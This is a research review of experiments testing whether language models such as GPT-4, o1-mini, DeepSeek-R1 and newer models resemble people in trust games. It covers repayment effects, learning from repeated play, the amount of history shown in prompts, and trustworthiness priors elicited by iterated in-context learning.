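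Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each participant to state the minimum probability of a trustworthy partner at which they would trust. Xie and colleagues thought that models would have trouble with this, so they told them the probability instead, in ten steps from 0.1 to 1, and recorded the share of personas who trusted at each step. GPT-4's share rose with the probability and followed the human curve more closely than any other model's. For example, a police officer persona refused at 0.1, writing that the risk seemed too great, and trusted at 0.9. Trusting would have earned him an average of $8.70 in the first case and $14.30 in the second, so both choices also fit the break-even rule. The shares for GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 and text-davinci-003, two of the weaker OpenAI models, also rose, but Vicuna-13b's did not.

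The human curve has to rise because researchers count anyone whose minimum is 40 per cent as trusting at 50 per cent too. A model that answers each question separately could give inconsistent answers, so the rise in GPT-4's curve counts in its favour. But Xie and colleagues judged from a plot how close the two curves were and gave no measure of the distance.

They also ran the risky dictator game, a version with the same payoffs in which chance decides the outcome instead of the trustee. If people demand better odds from a person than from chance, they must dislike being betrayed as well as losing money. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025) cites Bohnet and Zeckhauser's study as evidence that fear of betrayal makes people trust less. Xie and colleagues used the two games only to study risk and drew no conclusion about whether GPT-4 reacts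 to betrayal as people do.

### People and chance

A pair of lottery games directly compares trusting a person with betting on chance. In the gamble, the player chooses between a certain $5 and a 46 per cent chance of $10. In the other version, she can keep $5 or trust another player, who has a 46 per cent probability of sharing the gains with her. She gets $10 if he shares and nothing if he doesn't. The risky option in both games is worth $4.60 on average, slightly less than the safe one.

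In the human study, 54 per cent of people trusted the other player and 29 per cent took the gamble. For GPT-4 the figures were 72 and 21 per cent. Most of the other models also preferred the person to the gamble, with Vicuna-13b again the exception. Xie and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "prosocial preference", an inclination to trust other people that the odds alone don't explain.

But the two prompts also differ in that the gamble has no other player. In the version with a person, keeping the $5 leaves the other player with nothing, while trusting him gives him either $10 or $20, an average of $15.40. A persona might therefore choose to trust him out of kindness, whatever it thinks of his honesty.

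Generosity would explain the two largest differences between GPT-4 and people. It would keep GPT-4's gifts high when nobody can repay them, and it would lead GPT-4 to favor the lottery that benefits somebody else. The personas may have contributed. The six that Xie and colleagues print all have jobs, and most have noticeably good characters. For example, the pediatrician is compassionate, the police officer has a strict code of ethics, and a chef loves hosting dinner parties. Generosity doesn't explain why GPT-4 gambled less often than people did, but gambling less often is closer to what maximizes average winnings.

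A cleaner test would let chance decide how much money is returned but still give the rest to another participant. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) ran such a test in *Social Priors*, using an adapted version of Xie and colleagues' trust game. They first trained some copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented documents that described users of AI chatbots as mostly trying to help others, and other copies on documents that described them as mostly trying to exploit others. They then showed each copy a record of ten past exchanges and said that either a person or a random device had decided the returns.

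| Users described in training | Record of past returns | Sent to a person | Sent to a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Generous | $8.60 | $8.90 |
| Exploitative | Generous | $7.30 | $9.00 |
| Helpful | Poor | $4.30 | $5.40 |
| Exploitative | Poor | $0.08 | $7.19 |

In every row, the model sent more when the device decided. This is the opposite of GPT-4's preference in the lottery games, and looks more like the human fear of betrayal. The comparison isn't exact, because Kumar and colleagues used a different model, gave it special training and told it about past behavior. But it suggests that GPT-4's apparent preference for people may have depended on what the other player stood to gain.

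### How well GPT-4 matched people

Xie and colleagues describe GPT-4's behavioral alignment with people as "high". The main figures support this for the direction of the effects but not their size.

| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent in the trust game | $6.00 | $6.90 |
| Sent in the dictator game | $3.60 | $6.30 |
| **Effect of possible repayment** | **$2.40** | **$0.60** |
| Trusted a person at 46 per cent | 54% | 72% |
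| Took a gamble at 46 per cent | 29% | 21% |
| **Preference for a person over chance** | **25 points** | **51 points** |

Both effects go in the same direction in GPT-4 as in people, but GPT-4's repayment effect is a quarter of the human one, and its preference for a person over chance is about twice as large. Xie and colleagues defined behavioral alignment by which factors affect trust and how trust develops, so GPT-4 does well by their definition. But they also present the result as evidence that GPT-4 can simulate human trust, and for many purposes a simulation must also match the size of human effects. If a researcher had used GPT-4 to predict how much less people would hand over when repayment became impossible, the prediction would have been a fall of 9 per cent, compared with the actual 40 per cent.

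These ratios are imprecise. The published p-values imply that the human repayment effect could plausibly be anywhere from about $0.40 to $4.40, and GPT-4's from slightly below zero to about $1.30. These ranges overlap, so the true effects could be closer together than the averages, but the data are too noisy to show that GPT-4 responds to possible repayment as strongly as people do.

### Changing the trustee or the instructions

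Xie and colleagues also varied the description of the trustee in the basic game. When they replaced "player" with "female player" or "male player", GPT-4 sent $7.50 to women and $6.70 to men. This $0.80 gap is larger than the $0.60 drop in GPT-4's transfers when the recipient could not repay. Most of the other models also sent more to women, and the trustee's race also affected how much the models sent. Xie and colleagues give no human figures for these comparisons, so they cannot show whether the models reproduced a human bias or had a different one.

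Most models sent more to a human than to another language model. Vicuna-33b, for instance, sent $4.60 to a human and $3.40 to a language model. However, the prompts differed in more than the trustee's identity. The human version added a sentence to the persona saying that the other player was a real person, while the language model version replaced the player with "a complicated LLM". The word "complicated" may have led the models to send less.

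In another test, Xie and colleagues added a sentence telling the model either that it needed to trust its partner or that it must not. Most models sent less when told not to trust, but only a few, including GPT-4, also sent more when told to trust. Xie and colleagues concluded that it is easier to undermine a model's trust than to increase it, which would matter if someone wanted to sabotage an agent. However, the two sentences aren't equally strong, because "must not" is a prohibition and "need to" sounds more like advice.

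Text-davinci-003 normally sent $5.90. When told that it must not trust the other player, it still sent $4.60, a dollar more than people gave in the dictator game. Either the model largely failed to follow the instruction, or much of what it sent had little to do with trust.

### A small repeated game

Xie and colleagues also studied how trust develops by having 16 pairs of GPT-4 personas and 16 pairs of GPT-3.5 personas play the trust game over several rounds. They compared these with 16 human pairs from a 2004 experiment, taking the human results from its published graphs. They identified three patterns common among the human pairs and counted how many model pairs showed each.

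| Pattern | GPT-4 pairs | GPT-3.5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee usually returns more than the trustor sent | 14 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Return ratio stays stable, except in the last round | 14 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Amounts do not fluctuate often | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one GPT-4 pair, the trustee kept returning half of the tripled money, and the trustor gradually sent more, reaching $7 in the third round and $8 in the fourth.

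GPT-4 clearly behaved more steadily than GPT-3.5, but this test is easy to pass. Two players who sent $5 and returned $7.50 in every round would show all three patterns without learning anything about each other. The prompts also didn't tell the models how many rounds there would be, so the models had no reason to change their behavior in the last one, as people often do. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), however, found that GPT-4, Claude and Google's early chatbot Bard could imitate how people establish trust in a single round but repaid trust very differently from people in repeated games.

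### Whether the written reasons explain the choices

Xie and colleagues used the personas' written beliefs, desires and intentions as evidence of human-like reasoning. One GPT-4 persona wrote about "putting faith in people" in the trust game, while the reasons given in the dictator game concerned fairness and kindness. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 understood the difference between the games. They also argued that a model that gave intelligible reasons could not be sending random amounts.

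A model's stated reasons may not be what determined its choice. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) raises this objection to Xie and colleagues, citing research in which models' written reasoning was not faithful to their final decisions. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, found an example in another game. GPT-4 attributed a cautious choice to loss aversion. When they changed the rules so that bolder choices no longer increased the possible loss, GPT-4 still made the same choice.

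In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote its reasons before naming an amount, so the reasons could have influenced the amount. But a warm persona could also produce both warm words and a large gift without one causing the other. Researchers could test this by replacing a trusting paragraph with a suspicious one and letting the model finish the answer. If the amount didn't change, the paragraph had little effect on it. Xie and colleagues instead read selected examples, typically one from a persona that gave a lot and one from a persona that gave little.

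This objection weakens the claim that GPT-4 reached its decisions by a process like human reasoning. It doesn't affect the finding that GPT-4 sent less on average when repayment was impossible, which holds whatever GPT-4 wrote beforehand.

### Memory and other games

GPT-4 might also have resembled people because its training data included descriptions of the trust game and its results, which are common in the academic literature. Gao and colleagues tested for this kind of familiarity with two other games by asking eight models, 100 times each, to reproduce the instructions. The models were right 75 to 100 per cent of the time for the beauty contest, a classic game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. They were almost never right for the much less famous 11–20 game.

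In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. If you expect the other player to ask for 20, your best choice is 19, but if you expect them to reason the same way and ask for 19, your best choice is 18, and so on. People typically follow this reasoning for three steps and ask for 17. Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with each model, and most models, including GPT-4, usually asked for 19 or 20. Every model's answers were distributed differently from people's, although earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, which also tests how many steps ahead a player reasons.

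Memorization cannot fully explain GPT-4's results in the trust games. If it had been copying published findings, it should have given about $3.60 in the dictator game, but it gave $6.30. It could still have learned from its training data that people send less when nobody can repay them, which would be enough for it to give less in the dictator game, as people do. A better test would disguise the game, for instance as a loan of seeds between farmers, and use unfamiliar amounts.

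Gao and colleagues conclude that success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another, even a similar one. The 11–20 game measures strategic reasoning, not trust, so GPT-4's failure there doesn't refute the trust results, but it does mean that researchers can't assume a model will behave like a person in one game because it did so in another. Gao and colleagues also gave the models personas based on the demographic details of 143 Americans, but the answers became neither more varied nor more human.

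### Newer models

Researchers have since repeated parts of the experiment on newer models, and the match with people has not steadily improved. In Kumar and colleagues' version, the open model OLMo-3.1-32B, before any special training, sent an unfamiliar person only $2.30, a third of what GPT-4 sent. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, when told to maximize profit in a ten-round game, resorted to sending nothing even to a trustee who would have repaid them well.

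Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison, in *BehaviorBench*. (This is Yutong Xie, who did not work on the 2024 study.) They gave 20 models the rules of several economic games and compared the models' first moves with those of people who had played on an online platform. The numbers below are the average distance a model's answers would have to move to match the human distribution, as a percentage of the full range of choices. In a game with $10, a distance of 37 would mean $3.70.

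| Model | As trustor | As trustee | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1 | 19.6 | 25.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.3 | 18.6 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 29.5 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7 | 27.2 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.1 | 26.4 | 25.8 |

GPT-5.6 Terra matched human trustors well but was far from people as a trustee and in the dictator game. GPT-5.6 Sol did not match human trustors well. Because these distances don't show whether a model sent more or less than people did, and the study did not use personas like those in the 2024 study, the results can't directly confirm or refute those for GPT-4.

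All nine commercial models in the study had a distance of exactly 25.8 in the dictator game, most likely because they all gave the same answer nearly every time. This fits the review of earlier work in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), which finds that models become more deterministic as they become more capable. Huang and colleagues found that, across nine tasks including games and surveys, the general-purpose models with the best overall scores showed only 53 to 70 per cent of the human standard deviation.

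According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), models also divide money more fairly than people do in dictator games and cooperate more often in versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and neither newer models nor different prompts have removed these differences.

The models often describe human behavior more accurately than they reproduce it in their own play. When Huang and colleagues asked them to describe how a whole population would play, instead of making one move at a time, most general-purpose models came much closer to the human data. Averaged over all the games, Claude Opus 5's distance from that data fell from 26.7 to 8.9, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 24.9 to 6.5. A researcher who wants to know how people would divide their money may therefore get a better answer by asking one of these models for a forecast than by having it play the game 200 times.

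## Repeated trust games: whether models learn whom to trust

A trustor who plays only once has to rely on her general readiness to trust. If she plays the same partner many times, she can judge him by what he does, and her trust should grow if he repays her and shrink if he doesn't. Xie and colleagues' 16 pairs of GPT-4 personas revealed little about whether models adjust their trust this way, because most of the trustees repaid well and steadily. To test whether a model can tell a good partner from a bad one, researchers need to control the partner's behavior, so many use a program that repays at a fixed rate.

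### How people revise their trust

Psychologists often describe learning from experience with a simple rule, which goes back to Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 theory of conditioning:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × surprise

The surprise is the difference between what the partner did and what the trustor expected. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that surprise she adds to her expectation. Suppose Ana expects a return ratio of 0.40 and has a learning rate of 0.3. Her partner returns half of the tripled money in each of the first two rounds and nothing in the third.

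| Round | Ana expects | Partner returns | Surprise | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.50 | +0.07 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.32 |

Sending money pays only if the return ratio is above one third, so if Ana cares only about money, she now stops. The one betrayal lowered her expectation by more than the two good rounds had raised it because it surprised her more, even though her learning rate stayed the same. With a learning rate of 0, her expectation would never change, and with a rate of 1, she would always expect the last round to repeat.

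Once Ana stops sending, her partner has nothing to return, so she learns nothing more about him. Her expectation stays at 0.32 even if he would have repaid her from then on. Similarly, a trustor who starts out too suspicious to send anything never learns whether her partner would have repaid her.

Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, fitted a version of this rule to 148 people. Each person played 20 rounds with each of six partners, some labelled as human and others as AI. A program decided whether each partner repaid, with a probability of 25, 50 or 75 per cent. People invested less in partners who repaid less often, and the drop was steeper for partners labelled human than for those labelled AI.

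Tan and colleagues used separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes, and found that people had a lower rate for bad outcomes when they thought they were playing an AI. If Ana's rate for bad outcomes had been 0.1, she would have been at 0.41 after the third round and would have kept sending. A model therefore has no single human learning rate to match, because the rate depends on whom people think they are playing.

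### Fifty rounds with one partner

In *Human Behavior and Emerging Technologies*, Hang, Ling and Liu compared 100 people with ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in a 50-round trust game. DeepSeek-V3, the newest of these models, came out in December 2024. People adjusted their trust to how trustworthy the partner was, and they responded about equally to unexpected gains and to betrayals. Each model kept to its own fixed pattern and adjusted little or not at all to the partner's behavior.

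*Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless*, a preprint that appears to be an earlier stage of the same project, tested only one model, ChatGPT-3.5. The partners were either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and the instructions described them as either human or AI. People came to invest more in the trustworthy partners. ChatGPT-3.5 did not, and it consistently favored partners described as human, however they behaved. Tan and colleagues' participants, by contrast, invested about equally in human and AI partners at the start and came to favor the AI partners as the rounds went on.

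People in the preprint's experiment also adapted when they had a different partner every round. They were evidently learning about partners in general, as well as about a particular partner.

A model might send the same amount over 50 rounds for two different reasons. A language model has no access to earlier rounds unless they are in its prompt. If each prompt leaves them out, even a very capable model cannot learn from them. If the prompt contains the full record and the model still sends the same amount, it has failed to use the evidence. We therefore need to know how much history the prompts contained before we can use Hang and colleagues' result to judge the models' ability to learn.

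*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* found a similar gap between people and three early chatbots, ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard (now Gemini). In the repeated game, only Claude opened as people did, by sending over 60 per cent of its points, and only in its default mode, without a persona. ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more points in the repeated game than in a single-round game, as theory predicts, but Bard did not.

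The models also repaid trust differently from people, and they differed from people more in the repeated game than in the single round. This may be because an opening move requires only a general idea of how people play, which a model can learn from its training data, while later moves require it to respond to a particular partner.

### What the assigned goal does

In an early 2025 experiment, Li and colleagues showed that a few words in the prompt can determine whether a model adapts. Six models played ten rounds as the trustor, with a new $10 each round. Their partner was a program that always returned 0, 50 or 100 per cent of the tripled money. The opening of the prompt described the model as a helpful, profit-maximizing or risk-seeking assistant.

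Each model's score was its final earnings divided by the most that a player who knew the partner's behavior could have earned. That maximum is $100 against a partner who returns nothing, since the best plan is to keep all ten endowments. It is $150 against a partner who returns half, since every $10 sent brings back $15, and $300 against one who returns everything.

When told to maximize profit, o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, scored 1.00, 0.67 and 0.33 against these partners. A player who never sends anything ends with $100 whoever the partner is, and:

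- 100 ÷ 100 = 1.00
- 100 ÷ 150 = 0.67
- 100 ÷ 300 = 0.33

o1-mini got exactly these scores. It treated the best partner the same way as the worst, so its perfect score against the worst partner doesn't show good judgement.

The scores also reveal roughly how much the other models sent. A trustor who sends a total of S dollars over ten rounds and gets back a share r of the tripled money ends with 100 − S + 3rS dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, scored 0.90 for profit against the partner who returned half, which means that it ended with $135. Since 100 + 0.5S = 135, it sent $70 in all, or $7 a round. The same calculation for three of the models gives these averages per round, rounded to ten cents:

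| Assigned goal | Model | Partner returns nothing | Partner returns half | Partner returns everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | DeepSeek-R1 | $0.70 | $7.00 | $6.30 |
| | o1-mini | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| | o3-mini | $0 | $0 | $1.00 |
| Be helpful | DeepSeek-R1 | $0.80 | $9.10 | $8.50 |
| | o1-mini | $0.40 | $6.70 | $6.90 |
| | o3-mini | $0.80 | $9.40 | $9.40 |
| Seek risk | DeepSeek-R1 | $4.30 | $9.70 | $9.70 |
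| | o1-mini | $8.70 | $9.40 | $9.60 |
| | o3-mini | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

The OpenAI models could tell the partners apart. When told to be helpful, o3-mini sent almost everything to the partners who repaid and very little to the one who didn't. It sent that partner about $8 in total, which is consistent with sending $8 in the first round and nothing afterwards. But when told to seek risk, it sent all $10 in every round to a partner who never returned anything, and finished with nothing. When told to maximize profit, it was almost as unresponsive, sending little whether or not the partner repaid.

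DeepSeek-R1 adapted under all three goals, though much less well when told to seek risk. It sent no more to the partner who returned everything than to the one who returned half. This is reasonable for a profit-maximizer, since both partners return more than one third of what they receive, so sending either of them the full $10 earns the most.

Game theory offers some support for sending nothing, but the argument assumes a self-interested partner. Such a partner would keep anything sent in the tenth round, so the trustor would send nothing then. A partner who will receive nothing in the tenth round has no reason to repay in the ninth, and so on back to the first. The trustor can test whether the partner is self-interested by sending $1 in the first round, and can lose no more than that. If the partner turns out to return half every time, sending $10 in each of the other nine rounds earns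 an extra $45. The test is worth making even if the trustor thinks the chance of such a partner is only one in forty.

The models' written reasoning suggests why only DeepSeek-R1 made this test when playing for profit. One of the OpenAI models analyzed the incentives "in this one-shot game", although it had ten rounds to play. In a later round, o1-mini cited its record of sending $0 and receiving $0 as evidence that sending money brought no benefit. But a partner who has received nothing cannot return anything, which is the trap in the learning rule. DeepSeek-R1 also considered the game-theoretic argument, but then suggested that it could "test the waters" with a small amount.

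The prompt may be partly responsible. Its instructions, which closely follow those of the original trust game, told the model that it was "randomly matched" with someone it would not knowingly meet, but later stated that the partner would be the same in every round. Even DeepSeek-R1 concluded in one transcript that it was probably facing a new person each time, in which case there would be no reputation to build. When Li and colleagues removed the statement that the partner was the same, o1-mini's behavior did not change substantially. But they always kept the wording about random matching, so they did not test whether a clearer prompt would have helped.

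In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado found that models that reason before answering cooperated less than other models across six games of cooperation and punishment. This fits with o1-mini sending nothing, but reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 reasons too.

Li and colleagues had no human comparison group. Their scores measure how profitably each model played, not how closely its play resembled a person's. Nobody knows how much people would have sent to these partners after being told to maximize profit or seek risk.

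### How much of the past the model sees

Li and colleagues started a new conversation in every round and normally told the model only the average amounts it had sent and received so far. Averages don't show the order of events, so a partner who repaid well for five rounds and then kept everything for five looks the same as one who did the same in reverse order, though a person would probably trust the second partner more.

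Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, changed the amount of history directly. (This is Jiayuan Liu, who did not work on the study of gambles.) Seven open models played against copies of themselves in four games, including a version of the trust game, for up to 500 rounds. The prompt showed between 0 and 80 past rounds. These are the percentages of cooperative choices in the trust game for five of the models:

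| Model | No past rounds shown | 2 shown | 10 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.4 | 51.2 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2 | 50.8 | 32.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.4 | 92.7 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5.3 | 98.0 | 90.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.5 | 37.8 | 39.3 |

The same model can appear almost completely distrustful or highly trusting depending on whether its prompt includes two earlier rounds. Longer records usually reduced cooperation again. With 80 rounds visible, Gemma-3-12B cooperated only 9.5 per cent of the time.

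That decline is not necessarily a failure to learn, because each model was playing a copy of itself and had good reason to trust it less after it defected. To separate the length of the record from its content, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. Unlike the models in the 50-round study, these models were clearly responding to the record. Past defections that remained in the prompt seem to have kept them from rebuilding trust. People may have the same trouble. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people also cooperated less when they had a very long memory of past play.

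Making the models reason in writing often made the decline in cooperation worse. In the most extreme case, with 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it answered directly but only 6.9 per cent of the time when it had to reason first. Liu and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning tends to list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. The content of the reasoning matters, though. After the researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from a different game, its cooperation in the trust game with 80 rounds visible rose from 35 to 100 per cent.

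More evidence can even move a model's trust in the wrong direction. Kumar and colleagues showed their specially trained copies of Qwen3-32B either three or ten past exchanges in which a person had returned very little. The copies trained to see AI users as helpful sent nothing after three such exchanges but $4.30 after ten. Under the learning rule, seven more low returns should have reduced the expected return further.

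The same experiment shows that a model can form an expectation without acting on it. After ten generous exchanges with an AI user, the copies trained to see users as helpful and those trained to see them as exploitative both expected to get back about $15 if they sent $10. Yet the first group sent about $8.60 and the second only $3.70. A researcher who looked only at the amounts sent would have concluded that the second group learned less from the record.

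### Newer models

Recent models are good at judging who has been reliable from a record of past interactions. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models received a history of their interactions with several other models and had to identify the most reliable one. Most succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when the questions came from MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. On GPQA, a much harder set of science questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash still succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time.

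Trust involves taking a risk, however, and picking out the best partner does not. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, built a game in which failing to check a partner could be fatal. Four agents try to escape a room by giving a four-part password, and each can work out only one part. Three agents run on the model under test and the fourth follows a script. An agent can pay a coin to check another's part. An agent that gives a wrong password dies, but if nobody gives a password in a round, one agent dies at random.

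Chen measured trust by how much less a model checked its teammates than a version of itself with no memory of earlier games. This resembles McAllister's observation that managers check up less on colleagues whose competence they trust. When the scripted agent was always right, the number of checks per game fell as follows:

| Model | Without memory | With a reliable partner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
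| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 |

The four larger models adapted strongly, GPT-5.4-mini adapted a little, and the fall for Gemini 2.5 Flash was not statistically significant. Flash's agents were so cautious, checking often and committing rarely, that 99 per cent of their deaths happened because nobody gave a password.

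These totals include checks on all the teammates, so they do not show whether a model had learned whom to trust. To find that out, Chen looked at whose work the models checked after the scripted agent made a mistake in the first game. GPT-5.1 aimed 48 per cent of its checks at that agent's part, compared with 7 per cent without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28 per cent, compared with 3 per cent. The share for the two Claude models stayed at about a quarter. They checked about as much as they did with a reliable partner, or more, but did not single out the agent that had failed.

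Trust could also fall after it had formed. When the scripted agent was right for three games and then wrong in two, Opus's checks rose from 1.3 to 2.5 per game. Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the agent responsible after two failures in a row, but only 24 per cent when the two failures came four games apart. The simple learning rule doesn't predict such a large gap, because it doesn't account for whether failures come together.

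This may be because the agents carried a running summary from one game to the next instead of a full record. Chen suggests that two failures in a row can lead to a fixed judgment that the partner is unreliable. The same model might have responded differently to a full list of results.

Chen's experiment had no human group either. It shows that not all language models are as inflexible as the older chatbots, but it doesn't show whether newer models gain and lose trust at the same rate as people. To find out, researchers could give newer models the 50-round game with the full record in the prompt, or have people play the escape game.

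## Expected repayment: recovering a model's prior beliefs about trustworthiness

Ana began the learning example expecting her partner to return 40 per cent of the tripled money, although she knew nothing about him. Statisticians call this kind of belief, held before seeing the evidence, a prior. A prior is usually a distribution, which spreads probability over a range of values. Ana might think 0.40 the most likely return ratio but also consider 0.20 or 0.60 possible. The more widely her prior is spread, the faster evidence will change her mind.

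Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, estimated the priors of 20 language models and compared them with how much people return in real trust games. They used an indirect method because a single answer about what share trustees usually return would not have shown how confident the model was.

### The Beta-Binomial model

Yan and colleagues treat a trustee as if he decided about each dollar separately and returned it with probability r. If he receives $15 and r is 0.4, he returns $6 on average, though in a particular game he might return $4 or $8. The amount he returns follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 15 tosses of a biased coin. Over many games, his return ratio averages r.

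They describe the prior with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. It helps to think of these as dollars from imaginary earlier games, with α returned and β kept. The mean of the distribution is α ÷ (α + β), and the larger the total, the narrower the curve. Updating on new evidence only takes addition:

new α = α + dollars returned

new β = β + dollars kept

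For people, Yan and colleagues use a mean return ratio of 0.372 and a standard deviation of 0.114, both from Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis. The matching Beta distribution has α ≈ 6.3 and β ≈ 10.7, so this prior carries as much weight as 17 observed dollars. For example, an observer with this prior might see five trustees who received a total of $75 and returned $15.

- new α = 6.3 + 15 = 21.3
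- new β = 10.7 + 60 = 70.7
- new mean = 21.3 ÷ 92 = 0.23

The five trustees returned 20 per cent, so her expectation has moved most of the way from 0.37 to 0.20. The simple learning rule would give the same expectation with a learning rate of 75 ÷ 92, or 0.82. But her learning rate falls as she gathers evidence, and for the next $75 it would be 75 ÷ 167, or 0.45.

The model probably overstates how much she can learn from five exchanges. It treats $75 as 75 separate pieces of evidence, but a trustee who gets $27 and returns a third of it has made one decision, not 27. If each trustee counted as one observation, her expectation would fall only to 0.33.

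### How a chain of predictions reveals a prior

The method is called iterated in-context learning, and it comes from Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In-context learning is a model's use of information in its prompt, without any further training. Psychologists had already used the same kind of chain to study people's priors. In the trust game it works like this:

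1. The researchers choose a starting return ratio, such as 0.9, and use it to simulate five trustees who received $3, $9, $15, $21 and $27.
2. The model sees how much each of the five returned and predicts what share a new trustee will return.
3. The researchers simulate five more trustees, using the model's prediction as r.
4. The model sees only these five new exchanges and makes another prediction, and so on for 30 cycles.

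Each prediction mixes the evidence with the model's prior. The evidence itself comes from the previous prediction, so the starting value has less influence in every cycle, while the prior enters afresh each time. For an observer with the human prior, 82 per cent of the remaining distance from 0.372 survives each cycle on average. Her average prediction would change as follows:

| Cycles completed | Starting from 0.9 | Starting from 0.1 |
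|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Individual predictions still vary, because chance affects how much the simulated trustees return. If the observer draws each answer at random from her updated beliefs, the answers across many chains end up with the same distribution as her prior. Zhu and Griffiths explain that the chain is then a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical technique for sampling from a distribution when doing so directly is hard.

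Zhu and Griffiths tried the method on GPT-4 with tasks that psychologists had already given to people. In one task, GPT-4 saw ten coin flips and estimated how often the same coin would land heads in another 100. Most chains ended near 0 or 1, as if GPT-4 expected coins to be heavily biased toward heads or tails. The human chains had shown the same pattern, although Zhu and Griffiths could only compare the two by eye, using published graphs.

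### Twenty models compared with people

Yan and colleagues ran their experiments between November 2025 and January 2026. The prompt asked the model to imagine it was a "behavioral economics researcher", described the trust game, listed five past exchanges, and asked what fraction of the money the next trustee would return. The model had to answer with a single number. Yan and colleagues ran 30 chains from each of nine starting values, from 0.1 to 0.9, for a total of 270 chains per model. The chains typically settled within 20 cycles. By then, chains with different starting values were producing much the same range of answers.

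Yan and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare a model's whole distribution with the human one. For each possible return ratio, one divides its probability under the model's distribution by its probability under the human one and takes the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the model's probabilities. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

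GPT-4.1's prior was the closest to the human prior, with a divergence of 0.130. A bell-shaped prior with the same spread as the human one would have this divergence if its mean were about 0.06 above or below the human mean, but the measure does not show the direction of the difference.

Unlike people, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had priors with two peaks. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected trustees to return less than they really do. Even a small underestimate could matter to a trustor who wants to make money, because the break-even return ratio of one third is only just below the human mean. If she expects a ratio of 0.30, she expects to get back $9 for every $10 she sends.

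A model's divergence from people had no significant relation to how well it followed instructions or how highly users rated its answers. Models that gave riskier answers on a safety benchmark were somewhat closer to people (the correlation between risk and divergence was −0.58, p = 0.039), but this is weak evidence because it comes from one of three such tests.

### Whether the chain recovers a prior

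The method works only if the language model updates its beliefs roughly as a Beta-Binomial model does. Coin flips are a convenient test because the correct update is easy to calculate. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that language models often start with biased priors but update in a broadly correct way once they have seen enough flips. They attribute most of the remaining errors to the priors, which is favorable for Yan and colleagues because they want to measure the prior.

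*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. The researchers showed seven open models 100 coin flips, one at a time, and recorded the probability each model gave to heads. An observer who starts with α and β both equal to 1 should estimate (1 + heads) ÷ (2 + flips), which is 0.7 after six heads in eight flips. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models stayed too close to 0.5 and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

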